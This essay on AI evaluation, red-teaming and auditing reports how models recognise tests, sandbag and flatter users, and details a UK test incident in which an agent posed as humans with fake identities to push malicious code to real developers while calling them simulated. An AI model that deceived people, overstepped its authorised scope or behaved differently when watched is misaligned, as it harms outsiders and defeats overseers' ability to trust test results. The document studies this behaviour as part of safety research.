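Clymer and colleagues propose that a company should not release the assistant if the estimated risk is above the limit. This rule only matters if the company is prepared to follow it when doing so is inconvenient. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 had led a company to withhold its model.

Tests stopped a release in September 2026. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One evaluated whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other evaluated how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala,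 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

Neither result is an estimate of misuse, because the worry was about what the model might do during ordinary work. The uplift model wouldn't have applied, since there was no attacker whose hours could be counted. Jain's comparison with the previous model also required no estimate of absolute risk. Such a comparison is quick and catches deterioration, but it is reassuring only to the extent that the earlier model was safe. A company that accepted slightly worse results each time could end up with a much less safe model without any single release looking alarming.

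Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove every risk, because the company's own staff may still use it. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make that decision. The same company runs the tests, sets the limit the model must meet and loses revenue if the model fails. The company would still decide if it published a safety case, but if the safety case stated the limit before testing began, outsiders could at least see whether the company had changed it to let a model through.

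## Models that behave differently when tested

Benchmarks, failure forecasts and timed red-teaming are informative only if a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. It may not do so if it recognizes, or appears to recognize, that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), or if it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, noticed in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognised one of its scenarios as a test of alignment, or whether a model acts as its developers intend. Apollo compared this with the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know somebody is observing them. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* compared how models and people labelled scenarios as tests or real use, and found an average correlation of 0.8 between their labels, so a scenario that looks staged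 to a person will probably look staged to a model too.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Suppose the phishing company upgrades its assistant so that it can send email from a customer's account. Testers can prove that the assistant is capable of emailing everyone in the customer's address book by getting it to do so once. It is harder to establish its tendencies, such as whether it would send those emails without permission. Even if the assistant behaves well in ten runs, it might not in an eleventh with a harder task or a vaguer instruction.

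Testers also can't measure a model's tendency to misbehave by asking it to misbehave, because a model that complies has only followed an instruction. In a capability evaluation, they can simply tell the model to try its hardest. To test a tendency, they have to create an opportunity for misbehaviour and see whether the model takes it, but an obvious opportunity looks like a trap. UK AISI calls testing tendencies a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what models can do.

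A simple formula shows how awareness can distort the result. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let r_aware and r_unaware be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't:

measured rate = q × r_aware + (1 − q) × r_unaware

If the assistant recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. Customers, whose requests don't look like tests, would see a rate of about 5%. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate customers see.

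Tests can also overstate the danger a model poses. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, in which a model recognises that its surroundings are simulated. A model that thinks nobody real is involved may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Testing for sandbagging

A model that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, in a biology test could make its developer think it needed only weak safeguards. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making clear in the context that high scores might block the model's release or lead to unlearning, the removal of an ability after training. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task.

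Apollo also reviewed the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers. In 52% of the samples that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, this text showed moderate or stronger signs that the model was treating the task as a possible alignment test. The figure was 0% for the comparison samples, which suggests that the incentive itself made the test recognizable.

GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it suspected that Apollo was testing for sandbagging. The near-perfect scores are slight evidence for the first explanation, since it must also have answered correctly on nearly all the samples without signs of suspicion. But this holds only if the written reasoning reliably shows what the model has recognised.

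Signs that models are aware of being tested have become more common. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more of them than before. Anthropic looks inside its models with interpretability tools, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of a test is connected to something the model does. A score of 6 or higher out of 10 means that awareness was connected to a concrete choice. According to results quoted in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

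cheema complains that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a reasonable complaint. The 43% is at best a rough value for q, and the size of the error also depends on the gap between r_aware and r_unaware.

### When the user is an AI researcher

Researchers can measure that kind of gap by changing what a model believes while keeping the task the same. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in an August 2026 study for Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, although they varied who the model believed it was talking to, not whether it believed it was being tested.

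Researchers gave Claude the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each user, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard exam questions, graded an assistant's replies, and responded to borderline harmful requests. None of these tasks related to the user's identity.

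The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the exam questions. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused outright about as often as it did with ordinary users.

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often when the user was Askell and 14 points more often when it was the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. With Askell, 22 models reported lower confidence in their own behaviour, and the drop was statistically significant for 16 of them.

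A shift of one or two points would rarely change a decision about a release. It is more worrying that the models' reasoning seldom revealed the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, but the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned it in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning it in 63%. If evaluation awareness works the same way, counting the traces that mention a test will underestimate it.

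The tasks mostly involved judgements instead of actions, and a model can recognise a researcher without suspecting a test, so the study doesn't show that models behave dangerously with strangers and well with researchers. But Zhong and colleagues point out that many alignment tests use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real, important ones.

### The UK incident of July 2026

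In July 2026, an AI agent attacked real people during a test while describing them as part of the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models on them a total of 122 times. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, staff allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. Both were common practice at the time.

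On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour and then reviewed the records. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents had taken against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The 17 actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

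In the most serious run, the testers' instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report summarising Anthropic's assessment, reports that Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where developers share code, and concluded that the machine might download malicious software from there. It picked a GitHub project belonging to human developers who had nothing to do with the test.

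Mythos 5 proposed a malicious code change to the project and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer examined the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. The agent then used another fake identity to vouch for the change. When a reviewer objected, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainers never accepted the change, and the agent kept pressing them until it ran out of tokens.

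UK AISI has found no real-world harm from the behaviour, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". To find out whether this was a reasonable mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They condensed its earlier work into a summary, as agents often do during long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the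 maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A company that tests its agent by asking what it would do could still get a misleadingly good result.

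The model often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was simulated, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

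Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this, but they can't check without more information about Anthropic's training process.

Anthropic ran its own replays and got a more encouraging result for the start of the attack. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up. This could also explain why the institute's additions, which came after the agent had settled on its plan, had so little effect.

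Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model use this kind of social engineering against real people. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in an earlier case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, because this time the agent tried permitted methods first. It also said the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Those safeguards would help the public, but they don't improve the underlying model's behaviour.

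### Whether newer models are safer

To see whether the problem went beyond one transcript, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran each model on them two to five times. They counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which the model stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason the model gave when it didn't go ahead |
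|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
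| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but they gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because it usually said, correctly, that its tool results were fake. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because most of its runs were due to continue when they reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

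UK AISI says it can't tell whether the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 reflects better alignment, because the newer models suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The drop also appeared in Anthropic's replays, where newer models began the attack at most 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed.

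The institute's caution seems right, because better training and greater awareness of being tested would both lower the attack rate in a recognisable test, but only better training would lower it in real use. Results also depend on the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in another set of simulations by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both sets of results show an improvement, but a reader who saw only the 0.3% figure would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

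### The trouble with realistic tests

The obvious way to make models less likely to notice they are being tested is to make tests more realistic. An open internet connection adds realism, but it also allowed Mythos 5 to reach real people. UK AISI has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. It is also building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run, and adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

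Other testers have connected agents to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A wider search of roughly 481 million found no others of similar or worse severity. UK AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

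These incidents also weaken a common excuse for bad results, that the model misbehaved only because it knew the situation wasn't real. Models can believe this even when the situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that simulation awareness appears in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though that traffic is real work. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

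### A game with a hidden objective

Testers who can look inside a model depend less on its behavior. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a blind auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score replies during training, and not to reveal that this was its objective. For example, the model learned that these programs gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

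Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out what it was pursuing. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model inputs and read its replies.

This suggests that a test limited to conversation can miss a model's concealed objective, even when the testers know they are looking for something. The evidence is weak because only one team had the restricted access, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data in the game was also unusually revealing, since the researchers had planted documents in it that described the flaws. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence. Still, most outside testers of commercial models have roughly the same access as the team that failed.

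### Watching models in real use

Some auditors would rely less on staged tests. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, argues that test environments can't be trusted alone. Auditors, in Chiodo's view, have to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced by having people evaluate random samples of real use. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," Steinhardt told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

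Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, supports Chiodo's view. Anthropic reviewed the model for alignment problems for 24 hours before its staff began using it more widely as an agent, but long tasks on real networks are hard to reproduce in a day of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring its staff's use of the model.

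But a sample of real use can reveal a failure only after it has affected somebody. That may be acceptable for a clumsy email, since the phishing company can apologise and fix the assistant, but it is much less acceptable for an attack on widely used software. Sampling also covers only what people currently do with a model. Few users would leave an agent working for days on a nearly impossible hacking task, so a sample of ordinary conversations probably wouldn't have predicted what Mythos 5 did in July.

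OpenAI's method of having a new model continue past ChatGPT conversations falls between the two positions. The conversations are real, so they contain fewer signs of a test, and the model's replies never reach a user. To test an agent, however, testers still have to simulate the websites, files and people it would deal with, and those simulations can reveal that it is being tested.

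## Harms that do not show in a model's answers

A model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use can still cause harm that nobody would notice by reading its answers. Suppose the phishing company's assistant refuses every fraudulent request, and millions of honest people use it to write job applications. Employers who receive hundreds of equally polished letters might stop reading them and go back to hiring people they know, even though a red team could check every letter and find nothing wrong.

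The core of the sociotechnical critique of red-teaming is that harm often depends on people, organisations and circumstances as well as on technology.

### Where such harms come from

Some harms build up through repeated use. If an assistant sharpens a user's angry messages to a relative every week for a year, and never suggests waiting a day before sending one, it may help to end the relationship. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites early evidence that chatbots do the most damage through continued contact, for example when they keep flirting with users who have rejected them.

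Other harms depend on the setting. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) discuss an AI system that warns control-room operators when leaking hydrogen is about to reach a flammable concentration. A correct warning does little good if operators doubt it because of a recent sensor glitch. If the system is very reliable, operators may instead stop paying attention. The researchers propose adjusting ordinary risk estimates by a factor between 0 and 2, which rises above 1 when, for instance, operators lack training. They suggest what to measure but not how to calculate the factor from the measurements.

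An organisation's choices can also cause harm. The company in the phishing example might promise to close abusive accounts within a day but employ only two people to do it. Testers could not discover the resulting backlog by prompting the model.

Finally, some harms exist only across a population. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A single assignment looks unremarkable, but testers can detect the pattern by comparing many answers. Those answers would still not show what employers do with job applications.

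### Harms on which people disagree

Even when a harm does appear in an answer, people may disagree about whether it is one. Feffer and colleagues sorted research papers by this difference. They call a risk "consentive" if people agree on its definition and its danger, as with leaks of private information, and "dissentive" if they don't, as with hate speech. They present the two types as ends of a spectrum, which seems right. Even phishing, which they count as consentive, is not quite settled, because companies train their staff with fake phishing emails, so there can be a legitimate reason to write one.

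A red team's verdict on a disputed harm depends on who is on the team. Suppose 40% of the public would call a certain reply harmful, and a team of five people decides by majority vote. If the company picks the five at random from the public, about 32% of teams would record a failure. If it recruits them from a group in which 80% object to the reply, 94% of teams would. If it recruits from a group in which 20% object, 6% would. Nearly everyone objects to a leak of somebody's medical records, so all of these teams would almost certainly record that as a failure.

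A larger team makes the verdict more consistent but not necessarily better. If 40% of people object to a reply, a random team of 101 people deciding by majority vote would still clear it about 98% of the time, even if those who object are the people the reply insults.

Google faced a dispute of this kind in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces the pictures to a hidden step that added words about diversity to users' requests, so that pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't all show white men. Some people thought a model shouldn't repeat historical bias, while others thought removing it falsified history. A red team from the first group might have approved the step after looking at the pictures of chief executives.

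It seems better for a company to test for disputed harms and report who judged them, because testing only for harms that people agree on would ignore many of its users' complaints. Testing for disputed harms does have real drawbacks. Feffer and colleagues worry that research on disputed risks takes attention from those people agree on and makes models refuse harmless requests, such as where to buy a can of Coke.

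### Who decides what counts as a risk

Researchers often take their definitions of harm from whatever dataset they use. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with 22 people who create or reuse sets of red-team prompts. The researchers identified 107 candidates from public datasets and papers and invited 76, starting with those whose work was most widely used.

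Twenty of the 22 described red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, in which success means finding many different failures. The other two described it as detecting content already defined as inappropriate. Nineteen worked only on single exchanges, so they would have missed anything that develops over a conversation.

The ten researchers who reused existing datasets mostly inherited their categories of harm. Others made personal choices. One concentrated on illegal acts, which they considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third removed HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts after disagreeing with their labels. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because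 the law there differed from the law at home.

None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. The researchers conclude that practitioners tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and which users are at risk, such as teenagers or older people.

All the participants had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students, while only three came from industry. The study is therefore better evidence about the people who supply public datasets than about company red teams, some of which consult psychologists and doctors. However, companies and outside evaluators who use public datasets such as HarmBench also adopt the definitions in them.

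Singh and colleagues reached a related conclusion after interviewing 26 people, surveying the literature and observing three public red-teaming events. Their interviewees disagreed about what models should do and even about whether a test for fairness counts as red-teaming. One who worked on responsible AI said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Singh and colleagues also found that the public can test only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct say in those still under development.

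### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

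Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on emotional reliance.

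OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

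OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It committed to treating problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

The GPT-4o case only partly supports the sociotechnical critique. Sycophancy appears in individual answers, and a benchmark can measure it once someone thinks to build one. But the answers couldn't show how months of flattery affect a person who relies on the model for advice. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the problem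 because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

It is also easy to side with the testers in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't disclose how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If a tester felt that every second model was slightly off, a rule that any such feeling blocks a launch would stop half of all launches. A more workable rule might be that someone has to find the cause of the feeling before the launch.

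### Inviting the public

One proposed remedy is to recruit testers from outside the industry. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* argues that in-house teams are too uniform and favour the developer's own definitions of harm. It describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in late 2024.

The first was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, false travel information, or spoilers for films and television. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a security conference in Virginia. The testers there attacked systems from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red-teaming.

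The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 people at the CAMLIS event found 139 new ways to break the systems. Nobody has published the full results, reportedly for political reasons, so the public could learn very little from an exercise meant to serve it.

The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the exercise produced data for building new benchmarks and showed where more work was needed, and Singapore's government is pursuing that work.

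The Singapore exercise is the best argument for public red-teaming, because somebody who grew up with a language can recognise an insult that an engineer in California would miss. The American exercises did less to address disputed harms, because the organisers had already chosen what counted as a failure, and picking the highest scorers selects for skill at attacking models rather than for a variety of views. Several of the paper's authors also work for Humane Intelligence. Their claim that a broader public finds more is plausible, but they give no figures comparing public teams with in-house ones to support it.

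### NIST's three kinds of test

The first American exercise was part of a larger programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which NIST designed to look beyond a model's answers. ARIA tests each application in three ways. In model testing, an engineer runs a fixed set of prompts to confirm that the application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then answer questions about it. NIST hopes that field testing with many people will show how often, and for whom, an application does good or harm.

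*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used deliberately harmless tasks to represent real risks. Television spoilers represented private or dangerous information, meal planning represented the risks of personalisation, and travel planning represented confident falsehoods. For example, a field tester might plan a meal around an allergy, while a red-teamer tried to make the application include the allergen in the recipe.

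*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed three of the applications using ratings from expert annotators, 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. The scores, which NIST (2025) also published, run from 0 to 10. A higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

| Type of test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
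| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The columns involve different models and tasks, so the table can't show which application is best. But a different type of test produced the worst score for each application. Red-teaming alone would have missed how dissatisfied the television guide's ordinary users were. They rated it 5.00 on average, while annotators who read the same kind of conversation rated it 3.58.

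By contrast, the meal planner did badly on the fixed prompts, but its field testers gave it a reassuring 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model may do poorly on scripted prompts, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The first would be the most worrying, because a user with a nut allergy could be pleased with a recipe without noticing that it contains nuts.

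Even these simple tasks produced disputed cases. In the raw annotations from the whole pilot, annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules 741 times. They recorded a violation 185 times and couldn't decide 111 times (15%). If trained annotators sometimes can't decide whether a response contains a spoiler, they will probably find hate speech harder to judge.

The pilot shows that the three types of test can disagree, but it was too small to show why. The model test for the television guide used only three prompts. Nineteen field testers are also too few to reveal which groups an application harms. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models, and they didn't calculate the uncertainty in them.

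The field test was also brief. Each person used an application for a task and then filled in a questionnaire, which covered how likely they were to cook the meal but not whether they cooked it or became ill. A test like this would probably have missed the harm in the GPT-4o update, since users liked that model at first too. The test was even further from measuring effects on whole populations, and NIST mentions the workforce only as something that ARIA might examine later.

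### How far red-teaming can stretch

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it need not be limited to a model's answers. Majumdar and colleagues argue this from the history of red-teaming and from cybersecurity practice, without new experiments. They would keep testing models but also red-team the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the red team would ask who might suffer if the product succeeds. During design, it would ask how users might come to rely on the product too much.

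Singh and colleagues likewise want AI red-teamers to borrow more from older forms of the practice. One is the pre-mortem, in which people assume that a plan has failed and work out what went wrong. (The two works aren't fully independent, since the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit, co-produced one and employs or hosts two authors of the other.)

This reply works well for finding risks. If the phishing company held a pre-mortem, somebody might well think of the employers who stop reading application letters. The hydrogen terminal could run a drill in which a correct warning follows a false one, and see how the operators respond. Testers can also hold long conversations, play vulnerable users and work in more languages.

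One practical objection is that a developer whose model runs inside thousands of products can't examine every setting. The companies that build those products know the settings better, but as *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* points out, they may lack the means to test for themselves, or simply trust that the model is safe.

A wider red team can imagine these harms but is much less useful for measuring them. A tester who pretends to be lonely for a week doesn't become dependent on a chatbot, and a pre-mortem can't establish how many employers have changed the way they hire. Measuring such harms requires studies that follow real users and institutions over time, and some of the harm will have happened before the results arrive.

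A more varied red team cannot settle a dispute about values. It can report, for example, that 40% of its members found a reply harmful and say who those members were. This is far more informative than a simple pass, but somebody still has to decide whether 40% is too many.

Widening a red team also doesn't give it more power to make a company act. A larger or more diverse group might have described the problem with GPT-4o better, but the decision would still have belonged to people who trusted the A/B test more.

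## What an audit checks that a red team does not

The public knows that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update because OpenAI chose to disclose this. Nobody could have learned it by prompting the model. An auditor could have asked for the testers' comments, the A/B test results and the notes from the launch decision, whether or not OpenAI chose to publish anything.

Auditors use red-team results too, but they treat them as claims to check. Suppose the phishing company announces that outside experts attacked its assistant for four weeks and never got a fake bank email. An auditor would check the logs to see whether the exercise happened as described, including which version the experts attacked, what their instructions were and how many hours they worked. If they spent two of the four weeks waiting for their accounts to be set up, the announcement is accurate but misleading.

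The company's conclusion may also go further than its evidence. Four weeks of testing without a fake bank email doesn't show that the assistant is safe from fraud in general, especially if nobody tried fake invoices. The auditor can reread a sample of the transcripts as well, in case the judge passed emails that a fraud investigator would have flagged.

The company might also have run other exercises without disclosing them. Suppose it hires five red teams to attack an assistant with a serious weakness, and each team independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The chance that all five find it is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the company has about a 92% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish, although most of the teams will usually have found the weakness. A reader of the clean report can't tell that the other exercises took place, but an auditor with the company's contracts and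 invoices probably can.

An audit also checks what the company did with the red team's results. If the company promised to fix every serious failure before launch, the auditor can compare the dates of the fixes with the launch date.

### The company as the unit of study

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover four categories of risk:

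- Intentional misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
- Information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

A red team that only talks to the phishing assistant can learn a lot about misuse and something about unintended behaviour, but it will learn almost nothing about who can copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered all of them except those that didn't involve general-purpose AI or didn't do very significant harm. They deliberately left out structural risks, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, so the audit also wouldn't cover employers who stop reading polished job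 applications.

They also argue that auditors should study the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the danger the company poses. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. The phishing company could make all of them possible:

- It might have the public assistant audited while a large customer uses a version with weaker filters.
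- It might loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that the audited set-up no longer exists.
- The model might refuse fraudulent requests in a chat window but cause harm once other software lets it carry out long tasks with several tools. (The reverse is possible too, since good controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.)
- The website might be secure while the weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the assistant without its filters.

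To avoid such errors, auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, so hardware use that the company can't account for may point to a model it hasn't disclosed. Governance includes who can stop a launch and whether staff feel free to object to one.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit of all this could take a few weeks or several years, and readers need to know which kind they are relying on. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The access each level provides mostly determines the fourth column of the table.

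| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | The company's written statements, for example about how it trained the model | Yes, after early pilots |
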